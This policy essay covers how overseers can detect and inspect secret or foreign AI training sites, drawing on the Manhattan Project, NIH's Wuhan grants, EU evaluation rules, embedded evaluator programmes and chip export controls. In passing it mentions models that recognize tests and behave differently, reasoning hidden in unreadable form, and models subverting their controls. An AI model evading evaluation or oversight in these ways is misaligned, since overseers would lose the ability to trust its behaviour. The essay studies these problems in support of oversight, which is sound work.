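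Nobody could hide the building work at Hanford. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, picked the area in January 1943. It had the Columbia River to cool the reactors and two dams nearby for electricity, according to the Nuclear Museum. The government took over about 2,000 parcels of land. An Army memorandum in the National Security Archive shows that it bought 683 of them directly and took about 1,200 through court filings, mostly in the summer of 1943. About 45,000 people worked there at the peak of construction. They and the families who had lost their farms could see an enormous plant going up, but very few people knew what it was for.

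The land purchases soon drew the attention of Senator Harry Truman, who chaired a committee that investigated waste and corruption in defense spending. In June 1943 the committee began to ask about land near the town of Pasco. According to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*, Groves had the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, ask Truman to leave the site out of his investigation. In their call on 17 June, partly transcribed in the blog post *Truman* (2005), Stimson said that the plant was part of a very important secret development, and that he was one of the "two or three men in the whole world who know about it". That count can't have been literally true, since DuPont's engineers had to know what they were designing. Truman agreed to leave the site alone, on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility for it.

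Accounts differ on whether Truman or Stimson approached the other first. The Nuclear Museum describes Truman going to Stimson after noticing millions of dollars under the vague heading "Expediting Production". The transcript fits the Energy Department's version better, because Stimson raises the subject himself, though in response to a letter from someone on the committee's staff. In both accounts, the investigators had found the spending or the land without help, and a few words from a cabinet member stopped them.

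In July 1943 Truman wrote to Lewis Schwellenbach, a federal judge in Washington state, that the Hanford plant was for a secret weapon that would make a terrific explosion. In March 1944 he asked Stimson about waste at the site, and Stimson refused again. The Department of Energy maintains that Truman didn't know about the Manhattan Project before Roosevelt died in April 1945. But the letter shows that he had at least heard what Hanford was for, though he probably didn't know how the weapon worked or how large the whole project was.

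The rest of Congress knew even less, although it was paying for the project, which cost about $2 billion by the end of the war. In February 1944 Stimson and two colleagues told three House leaders about the bomb, and they briefed a few senators that June. These leaders then helped pass the funding without telling other members what it was for. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who investigated how this was possible, points to congressional leaders' firm control over legislation.

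The government announced the Manhattan Project on 6 August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and about two years and seven months after Groves had chosen Hanford. No overseer had exposed it. The announcement was also carefully managed. Wellerstein (2012), in *Editing Truman's Announcement of the Bomb (1945)*, notes that other people wrote the statement, which went out in Truman's name while he was at sea.

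Soviet intelligence had known about the bomb for years, and Stalin was already well informed when Truman hinted to him in July 1945 that he had a powerful new weapon. The secrecy was therefore much more effective against American legislators, who followed the rules, than against the Soviet government. The war explains why Truman gave way, and most people at the time would probably have approved. But he accepted a personal assurance that he had no way to check, although the committee could have asked for one cleared investigator to examine the costs.

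### American grants for virus research in Wuhan

The Wuhan Institute of Virology did its American-funded research openly and published papers about it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, funded the work through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that passed part of the money to the institute. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the department's internal watchdog, examined this arrangement in *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023). The audit covered three grants worth about $8.0 million between 2014 and 2021. EcoHealth had passed $1.8 million of this to eight partners, including the Wuhan institute. The auditors looked only at oversight and did not judge the science.

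As a safeguard, one of the grants required EcoHealth to tell NIH immediately if an experiment produced a virus with more than ten times the growth of the natural strain. NIH could then order a further review. NIH later concluded that an experiment in the grant's fifth year, which ended in May 2019, had exceeded this limit.

NIH thought EcoHealth should have reported this experiment immediately, but learned of it only from a routine progress report that arrived nearly two years late. The report was due at the end of September 2019. EcoHealth started a draft in NIH's online system that July but didn't submit it until 3 August 2021. NIH's rules required it to follow up within 30 days of a missed deadline, but the auditors found no sign that it had asked for the report before July 2021.

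EcoHealth disputes part of this. It said it had trouble with the online system, but the auditors found no evidence of that. It also said the result came from an experiment it had reported a year earlier, and NIH couldn't determine whether the two experiments were the same. The auditors agreed with NIH that an annual report doesn't count as immediate notice, but they also found that NIH had never clearly explained how and when EcoHealth should give that notice. A company could use similarly unclear rules to delay a report about an AI model.

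In November 2021 NIH asked for the original laboratory notebooks and electronic files from two years of the research. EcoHealth had a contractual right to examine the institute's records and passed on the request, but the institute didn't respond. NIH's deputy director for outside research told the auditors that the files might never arrive. The institute had cooperated for years, and EcoHealth staff had met its researchers in person at least 20 times between June 2014 and December 2019. It stopped cooperating after the pandemic began, when its records had become much more important.

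The American grant system made this worse because NIH has no direct relationship with an organization that receives its money through someone else, and relies on the main recipient to monitor the work. The HHS Office of Inspector General points out that monitoring abroad then depends on the cooperation of the foreign partner and sometimes of its government. The law also required EcoHealth to list its payments to partners in a federal database, but it failed to do so for at least five years. NIH noticed only in 2020, so for most of that time nobody could have learned from the database that money was going to Wuhan.

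NIH also acted clumsily. In April 2020 it terminated the grant "for convenience", which isn't a valid reason under its rules, and failed to tell EcoHealth that it could appeal. NIH had to reinstate the grant in July, but suspended it the same day. It finally ended the institute's part of the grant in August 2022.

NIH had similar problems with other foreign grant recipients. A later audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General, *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Receive 81 of 109 Required*, found that NIH had never received about three quarters of the audit reports these recipients owed it. In the 2022 fiscal year, NIH gave about $257 million to 224 foreign recipients. Much of the failure in the Wuhan case was therefore ordinary administrative neglect, since NIH was not looking for the late progress report, so nobody had to hide it.

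### How long exposure took

| Case | Who lacked information | What exposed it | Time until exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IvS and Lipetsk | Allied governments and most of the German parliament | Press reports, then captured archives | 1 to 5 years for the first reports; 20 years or more for the documents |
| INBIFO | US courts, the public and most of the company's staff | Lawsuits | 28 years |
| Hanford | The public and most of Congress | The government's own announcement | 2 years and 7 months |
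| Wuhan | NIH | Attention after the pandemic, then an audit | Nearly 2 years for the progress report; the notebooks never arrived |

An average of these times would be misleading because the known cases are a biased sample. Successful concealment leaves no record for historians to find. Germany's files became available because it lost a war, and Philip Morris's because it settled a lawsuit. If Germany had won and the company had never faced such suits, both cases might look like rumors today. The longest concealments are therefore probably missing from the list. Very short ones may be missing too, since historians rarely write about secrets that lasted only a few weeks. The cases can show how concealment works, but not how common it is or how often overseers succeed.

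Routine oversight did not fully expose the research in any of the four cases. The Allied inspectors, the House committee, Truman's investigators and NIH's grant managers all asked for information, and some came close to uncovering it. Exposure ultimately depended on journalists, opponents in court, those who held the secret or a crisis that drew wide attention. An overseer of AI sites should probably expect something similar and make it easier for reporters, litigants and employees to pass on what they know.

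### What carries over to AI

Companies can use intermediaries for AI research much as Germany and Philip Morris did. Besides using a subsidiary and an operator, a company could have a consultant receive the test results so that it has no copy itself. The INBIFO documents show that Philip Morris still approved every study, despite setting up several layers between itself and the Cologne laboratory. An official will therefore probably learn more by asking who approves a training run and who reads the results than by asking whose name is on the lease.

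Records held abroad are also a problem for AI overseers, and how serious a problem depends on who owns the site. Philip Morris owned INBIFO, so an American court could press the parent company until it produced the files. EcoHealth didn't own the Wuhan institute, and its contract was of little use once the institute stopped answering. A company's own AI site abroad is more like INBIFO, while rented capacity or a site shared with a host government is more like Wuhan. In every case, an overseer would do well to get copies of logs and test results while the work is under way and relations are good. NIH asked for the Wuhan notebooks more than two years after the research had ended.

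Companies can also easily keep most of the people at an AI site uninformed. Workers at Hanford could describe their own task but not the purpose of the plant, and data center technicians are in much the same position. This limits what any single insider can reveal. Uydess made his statement 26 years after Philip Morris bought INBIFO, and even he had pieced the story together by asking colleagues. Several people who each know a little may be as useful as one who knows everything, if they can all report to the same office.

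### What is different about AI

Model weights are far easier to move than anything in the older cases. Germany had to send forty engineers to the Netherlands, and Philip Morris had to post its samples through Switzerland. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer that in a little over 13 minutes, and a faster one could do it in under two. An inspector could have stopped Hanford's plutonium production by sealing its reactors, but sealing a data center would not stop anyone from using a copy of the weights that had already been sent elsewhere.

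Easy copying also makes secrets harder to keep. An employee can take thousands of pages of test results out of a building on a memory stick, and whoever leaked the Japanese documents probably had a much easier job than someone leaking a paper archive in 1977. But a company can also set its systems to delete messages automatically after a few weeks. Osdene had to destroy his papers by hand, and enough paper survived elsewhere for Diethelm and colleagues to reconstruct the arrangement.

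AI research can also move faster than the earlier research did, so similar reporting delays would matter more. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort took only days. If a report on an AI experiment arrived as late as EcoHealth's did, the company would probably have replaced the model several times by then, and the people who built it might have moved on to other jobs.

AI training is easier to oversee because it needs so much electricity. IvS could work from ordinary offices, and INBIFO looked like any other research institute, but a company that trains a frontier model in one place will find it much harder to hide its power supply.

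Hanford is the closest match to a secret AI site, because it too was a huge industrial plant that needed power and cooling water. Truman's staff noticed it within six months of the choice of site, from land deals alone, and investigators using satellite images and permit files might well find a modern equivalent sooner. The staff could learn the plant's location and get some idea of its cost from what was visible, but to learn its purpose they needed answers from someone with authority over it, and Stimson refused to give them.

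## Getting inspectors inside without giving away secrets

Stimson left Truman's committee to choose between trusting him and starting a public fight in wartime. An overseer of an AI site usually has more options, because a company can show outsiders part of its work and keep the rest secret. Deeper access lets overseers answer more questions but puts more of the company's secrets at risk, so they and the company argue mostly about how deep it should go.

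### Five levels of access

At the shallowest level, evaluators send questions and tasks to a model through an interface and study its answers. A worrying result is strong evidence, because a model that gives expert help with a dangerous virus in a test can also give it elsewhere. A reassuring result is much weaker evidence, because the company decides which version to connect and may have trained it to refuse requests that its own researchers' version would carry out. Some models also recognize tests and behave differently in them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also describes a timing problem. Outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development.

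Evaluators who have the weights and the source code can do much more. They can retrain the model briefly so that it stops refusing, study its internal calculations as it answers, and read the training code to see which behavior was rewarded. But they learn little about what the company uses the model for, and the company could give them the wrong weights. A cryptographic hash makes that harder. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the number. If the company hands over a hash of each model when it starts using it, it can't give evaluators a different version months later without being noticed. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights. A hash doesn't help if the company calculated it from the wrong file or never mentioned a second model.

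This level is also the riskiest for the company, because someone could copy the weights. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the company's own computers and taking away only their results.

Logs and staff interviews give a better picture of what people and models did. Logs can record training runs, the tasks that staff gave a model and alarms from monitoring systems, and staff may be able to explain in interviews why nobody acted on an alarm. In a 2025 pilot review of Anthropic's risk reporting, METR used existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on evidence that included five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report and answers to more than two dozen questions. But the company selects most of the documents, and evaluators can't ask for one they have never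 heard of. Employees may also say less if their manager will read the notes.

In a company's offices, evaluators can talk to researchers and search internal records. In its data center, they can count servers, compare the count with the power meter's reading, and check that a supposedly isolated network has no outside connection. But they can't tell which model is running by looking at the racks, and the company could move sensitive work to another site before they arrive.

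Visits can also be too short. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

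An embedded evaluator has several of these kinds of access for weeks or months. She can follow a model from one version to the next and notice when the company stops running a test. This suits research that changes daily much better than a single inspection does. But the company still sets the limits on her access, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may hesitate to publish a damaging report.

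### What the EU can demand

Besides requesting information, the EU's AI Office can examine a model itself. The grounds are in the EU AI Act's *Article 92*, and the procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026. An evaluation has five steps:

1. The AI Office establishes a reason. Either the company's answers to earlier requests were not enough to judge whether it complies with the law, or the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the EU's scientific panel. It must also consult the AI Board, in which the member states sit.
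2. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about internal tests and safeguards. This is optional.
3. The Commission issues a decision that demands access. The decision gives the purpose, the deadline, the technical means and the possible fines. It can also set a minimum speed for the connection, so that the company can't frustrate the tests with a slow one.
4. The company provides the access.
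5. Officials, or independent experts whom the Commission appoints, evaluate the model.

The Commission can demand an interface, source code, weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can also demand the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. The regulation lets this access match or exceed what the company's own employees have, as long as it suits the purpose of the evaluation.

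The Commission chooses the experts through an open call, a standing list, the scientific panel or a procurement procedure. It checks whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider, and looks at their contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert, with reasons, but has no veto.

Several rules protect companies' secrets. Experts must promise confidentiality, and the Commission must assess their information security before appointing them. If the Commission starts proceedings to fine a company, the company can mark business secrets in its documents. The Commission can reject these markings, but must give the company a week's notice before disclosing anything.

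The Commission can also order the company to switch off logs that record what the evaluators do. This keeps the overseer's tests secret from the company, which could otherwise train its model to pass them. But without the logs, the company might not catch an evaluator who was stealing something.

Neither the regulation nor Article 92 gives anyone the power to enter premises, inside or outside the EU. The phrase "access to the infrastructure used for hosting" does not extend to visiting a data center, because Article 92 mentions only interfaces and other "technical means and tools", and an implementing regulation can't create powers that the act behind it lacks. EU lawmakers normally spell out a right of entry when they want one. The EU's competition rules of 2003, for example, let Commission officials enter a company's offices, examine its books and seal rooms. Even under rules like those,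 officials would need the host state's permission to enter a site outside the EU.

This gap matters less for AI than it would for a chemical plant, because evaluators in Brussels can test a model on servers in Asia over a network connection. They would miss only what has to be seen on site, such as undeclared servers.

The bigger obstacle is probably the definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The AI Office therefore has power over a purely internal model only if internal use can count as placing the model on the market, which is unsettled.

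### What companies allowed in 2026

Before it had this power, the Commission depended on companies to offer access. In May 2026 OpenAI offered it access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. The Commission had also met four or five times with Anthropic about Mythos, the model that had started that year's debate on AI and cybersecurity, but had no access to it. The Commission's spokesman avoided the question of whether it had asked for access, and gave no specifics on how it would keep such access secure. The British AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos directly, so at that point a company's goodwill did more to get a regulator access than the EU's detailed law did.

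In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic acted first, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive this access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture (its technical design). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question these without revealing what they cover.

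The ban on seeing a model's architecture may be the most important limit. Evaluators often study the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If a company redesigned a model to do more of this reasoning in numbers that nobody can read, evaluators who couldn't see the architecture might detect the change only indirectly. A person familiar with earlier reviews told Reuters that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, and that this leads to disputes and redactions.

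Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture for its evaluations, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had this conflict at Enron, where in 2000 it earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work.

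OpenAI announced its program a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose the AI research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms are the most detailed of those made public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. OpenAI selects the staff the team can speak to. If any other employee approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report.

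Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another restriction, under which Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The other three assessors have narrower tasks. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), though Mother Jones notes that METR had proposed a broader scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it seems more like a contractor than an inspector.

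| | EU evaluation | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluators | The Commission | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Deepest access | Employee level or beyond, including weights | About that of a risk assessment team | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| What the company can withhold | Nothing that the decision validly demands | Customer data, privileged information, architecture | Information that is sensitive or technically hard to share |
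| Interviews | No power in the regulation | Evaluators can speak with staff | Pre-approved staff; others with OpenAI's knowledge |
| Changes to the published report | The Commission decides | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can request redactions |
| Entry to premises | No | Yes, by invitation | Yes, by invitation |

Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but concludes that the program doesn't meet the September promise. Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, is more critical. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Both points are fair, and OpenAI didn't have to admit any of the four assessors. But the rules on staff contact are a serious weakness, because an employee who wanted to warn Apollo about a secret site would have to accept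 that OpenAI would learn of the conversation.

A case at OpenAI shows how that risk could arise. In October 2026 the company dismissed three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right, but other staff may become more cautious either way.

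Companies also want a say in when findings are published. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but not for a finding that the company ignored its own rules.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which large AI companies signed in September 2026, adds little pressure because it is voluntary. CNBC quotes it as encouraging companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Illinois addresses auditors in legislation, SB 315, and a legal duty is harder to drop than a pledge. The European Commission is working on the more basic problem of how to judge an evaluator. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*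 describes a proposed system for scoring qualifications and independence, which the AI Office discussed with experts from 19 organizations.

Private evaluators have an advantage over officials at a foreign site because they enter as the company's guests and may need only a visa. A home state could therefore learn more about the site by pressing the parent company to admit private evaluators than by asking to send its own inspectors.

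### The conflict between detection and secrecy

Arms control negotiators have long faced a similar problem, because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also expose unrelated secrets. *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe's 2023 study of 24 military technologies, uses two properties to explain why states accepted inspection of some technologies and not others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, and it determines how closely inspectors must look. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors could learn.

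| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow range of uses | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to an agreement | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections |
| Wide range of uses | Warships and aircraft: agreement with limited inspections or none | Anti-satellite and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Nuclear plants are hard to judge from outside, since the same equipment can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But an inspector at such a plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage, but they worried only about their civilian nuclear industry. They also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow.

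Space technology had no such natural limits. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspecting satellites for hidden weapons could create an "unacceptable risk" by disclosing other information. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of properties the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. Military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, so inspectors would have to study their inner workings, which could reveal a great deal about other weapons and products.

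A remote AI site fits this description quite well. Distinguishability is low because the same chips can serve customers or train a secret model, and a general-purpose model is useful in almost every industry. But the theory concerns rival governments that fear for their armed forces. A company fears its competitors most, and a regulator or a non-profit doesn't compete with it. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that a company will show such an outsider a lot, even if it withholds the architecture.

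Overseers can also ask narrower questions. Vaynman and Volpe mainly consider whether inspectors can tell military AI from civilian AI, which may well be impossible. It is easier to check whether a company has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or whether it ran its safety tests before using the model. Evaluators can run a test on the company's own computers and take out only the score. Satellite inspectors in 1984 had no comparable way to examine the equipment without seeing it.

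So their pessimism seems justified for treaties between rival armed forces, but too strong for a commercial site. It is more convincing if a government also uses the site for military work. They propose regulating what states do with a technology instead of what states possess, but admit that this allows a response only after the damage is done. At a closed research site, outsiders might never see that damage.

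### Managed access at chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the best-developed method for inspecting companies without revealing their secrets. Vaynman and Volpe treat it as an unusual case. Chemical weapons have few military uses, but the chemical industry is enormous and pressed for limits on inspections to protect its trade secrets.

The result was managed access, or inspection under agreed limits. The inspected side can remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for particular banned chemicals, so that inspectors don't learn the recipe for a legal product. Inspectors can choose at random which buildings to enter. If the inspected state refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying.

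Most of these rules could apply directly to data centers. Staff could cover the labels on network equipment, and a program could report only whether a training run exceeded an agreed size. But a server may show no trace of its previous task, whereas chemicals leave residues in pipes and soil, so inspectors would need to see logs and power records going back weeks as well as the machines.

The system's strongest tool is the challenge inspection, which lets one member demand a check of any site in another member's territory, but no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. A 1998 US law also forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis. Managed access works well for routine visits to companies with nothing to hide, but it has a much shorter record against determined cheats.

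### The failed bioweapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program after joining it, partly behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would add inspections. By spring 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had a compromise text of about 210 pages that provided for declarations, random visits and investigations of suspected violations.

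On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The American ambassador argued that it wouldn't catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The American drug industry had long opposed routine visits. Its concern was understandable, because a microbe strain can be a company's main secret, and a few stolen cells are enough to grow more. Model weights can likewise be an AI company's main secret, and anyone who takes a copy can make more.

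The two American complaints conflicted, because stronger inspections would have exposed more secrets, while better protection for companies would have made cheating easier to hide. This conflict is very close to Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone. They count biotechnology as a narrow field only until 1953.

The American government was probably protecting its own secrets as well as those of its companies. Six weeks after the rejection, the New York Times revealed several secret American biodefense projects. In one, a government agency had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could build one unnoticed. Inspectors might have asked awkward questions about such work. A government that refuses inspection to protect its companies may also be protecting itself, which overseers should keep in mind when a company shares a site with its host state.

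### Drug trials abroad

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regularly checks research in countries where it has no authority, because drug companies test medicines there and use the results to seek American approval. In June 2010 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported that about 80% of the applications the FDA approved in fiscal year 2008 contained data from foreign trials, and that more than half of the trial sites were abroad. The FDA had inspected 1.9% of the sites in the United States and 0.7% of those in other countries.

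The FDA was nearly three times as likely to visit a site in the United States as one abroad, although most sites in both groups got no visit. Foreign inspections cost more and take longer to arrange, so distance reduces oversight even when nobody refuses the FDA entry.

The FDA can usually inspect foreign trial sites because companies want its approval, and it accepts data from many foreign trials only if it can check them on site when necessary. It needs no legal power over the foreign clinic to do this. An AI company that never sells its model has no approval to lose, so an overseer would need to make inspection a condition of something the company does want, such as chips or electricity.

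### The invented case: an access plan for the Malaysian site

In this hypothetical case, no authority has a clear right to examine both the model and the building, so access depends on the company's consent. We assume the California company agrees to let a private evaluation group carry out the following plan.

| Stage | What evaluators receive | What they can check | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
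| Before training | Planned compute, list of models and safety tests | Whether the run will pass 10^26 operations | Training methods |
| During training | Access to early versions; hashes of weights and logs | Changes in the model's abilities | The weights |
| Every week | Copies of logs and test results, held in California | Whether the work matches the plan | Customer data |
| At short notice | Entry to the Malaysian site; power records | Whether undeclared work is under way | Network design and equipment labels |
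| After an incident | Transcripts and private interviews | What happened and who knew | Names of employees, in public reports |

In this hypothetical case, most of the evaluators should work in California, where the managers and researchers are. At least one should live near the site in Malaysia, because a team flying in from California would take most of a day to arrive, and the company could stop or move a suspicious job in minutes. Evaluators should choose whom they interview and should not have to tell the company who approached them.

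The site has about 71,000 chips on the earlier estimate. With eight chips in each server, that makes roughly 8,900 servers, too many to check one by one. As at a chemical plant, the evaluators can pick some at random. For each one they compare its activity over the past month with the company's declared jobs. The chance of finding at least one server with undeclared work is:

- chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of servers with undeclared work)^(number checked)

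If 5% of the servers did undeclared work, evaluators who checked 60 would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only 1% did, they would have to check about 300 for the same chance. This assumes that the company can't predict which servers they will pick and that its activity records are genuine. Power readings from the Malaysian grid operator would help verify the records, since the company doesn't control those readings.

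The invented company could ask for redactions in the published report to protect its methods, but not to hide the size of the training run or that an accident happened. The evaluators would publish the reason for each redaction and send the unredacted report to one cleared official in California and one in Malaysia.

The plan has two major weaknesses. It can't detect a copy of the weights that the company runs elsewhere, and it works only while the company cooperates. If the company locked the evaluators out, they would keep the logs they already had in California, and an official would have to decide whether the refusal itself was a reason to act.

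## Controlling a site through its chips and its operator

A company that locks out its evaluators still needs chips, and often someone else's data center. Nearly all of the most advanced AI chips depend on American technology, so the United States can set conditions on their use that apply abroad. It can also make demands on the businesses that sell the chips or rent them out. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 uses this power to limit what Chinese companies can rent in other countries. The same tools could help oversee an American company's foreign site, although the government has hardly used them for that.

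### How export law follows a chip

US export law applies to a chip no matter who owns it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a license when a company ships an advanced chip from the United States, sends it from one foreign country to another, or passes it to a new user within a foreign country. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's AI chips, but they use American designs, software and machines, so US law covers those chips too. According to an article in the National Law Review (2026), a chip remains covered after a foreign company builds it into a server. Companies abroad have a strong reason to comply because BIS can cut off their supply of American chips without help from a foreign court.

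Since October 2022, American companies have generally needed a license to sell advanced chips to China. A year later, BIS extended the requirement to chips for companies headquartered in China and some other countries, wherever the chips would be installed. In May 2026, it confirmed that the requirement covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). These rules did not clearly stop a Chinese company from renting chips in a third country, because the chips stayed with their owner. BIS had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

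National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that as demand in China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the biggest importers of advanced AI chips. Smugglers probably took some of these chips on to China, but much of the new demand seems to have come from Chinese companies that rented them in those countries.

### The remote-access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license when a supplier knows that advanced chips are going to a data center that will give a restricted company access to a "significant volume of computing power". The data center can be in any country. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced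 AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

A volume of chips is significant if its total processing performance (TPP) is above 12 million. US export rules use TPP to measure chip performance. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with.

An operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing one cluster among several buildings. The rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as separate sites that work as a single pool. But it doesn't seem to add up what a customer rents from unconnected operators. A Chinese company that rented just under the threshold from each of ten such operators would have nearly ten times the threshold for any research it could split among them.

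The rule also covers companies that act for someone else. A data center may need a license if its customer is, say, a Singaporean firm that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Suppliers have to ask how the data center checks its customers, and whether restricted companies own or control any of them, even indirectly. If the data center can't or won't answer, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking.

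This control continues to apply after the chips are sold, whereas export controls usually focus on the sale. If a data center starts serving a restricted company years after its chips arrived, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and the owner or operator needs a license. Suppliers that ship chips without a license must warn the recipient about this requirement in writing.

Data centers that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. According to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (2026), BIS guidance issued on 1 December sets a deadline of 17 February 2027 for some of these operators. BIS will decide on applications case by case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. The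 rule is also somewhat confusing about systems that recommend products or posts. It exempts computing that serves only such systems, but Katten points out that the rule's introduction gives their operators only 90 days before they need a license.

BIS maintains that part of the restriction has applied since 2023, because a license was already necessary if a restricted company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* mocks this as a ban that nobody had noticed. The claim matters because BIS now advises companies that broke the supposed ban to report themselves. WilmerHale also questions whether existing law lets BIS regulate a computing service at all, since BIS had earlier supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it that power. BIS's best answer is that it is using an old power to control what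 people do with covered chips, not regulating cloud computing as such. A court might accept that, but operators outside the United States have good grounds to contest it.

### What 12 million TPP can do

The threshold can be converted into chips and training time, with the same H100 figures as before:

- TPP of one H100 = 989 × 16 = 15,824
- chips at the threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = about 758
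- operations per second at 40% utilization = 758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 = about 3 × 10^17
- time to 10^26 operations = 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) = about 333 million seconds, or 10.6 years

TechCrunch arrived at about 750 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The time would be about the same for other chips, because the threshold is based on performance and it takes fewer newer chips to reach it. Training with 8-bit numbers would halve the time to a little over five years.

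A restricted company that stays below the threshold at one site therefore can't train a frontier model there quickly enough to be useful. It could reach 10^24 operations in about 39 days and 10^25, the EU's cutoff for systemic risk, in just over a year.

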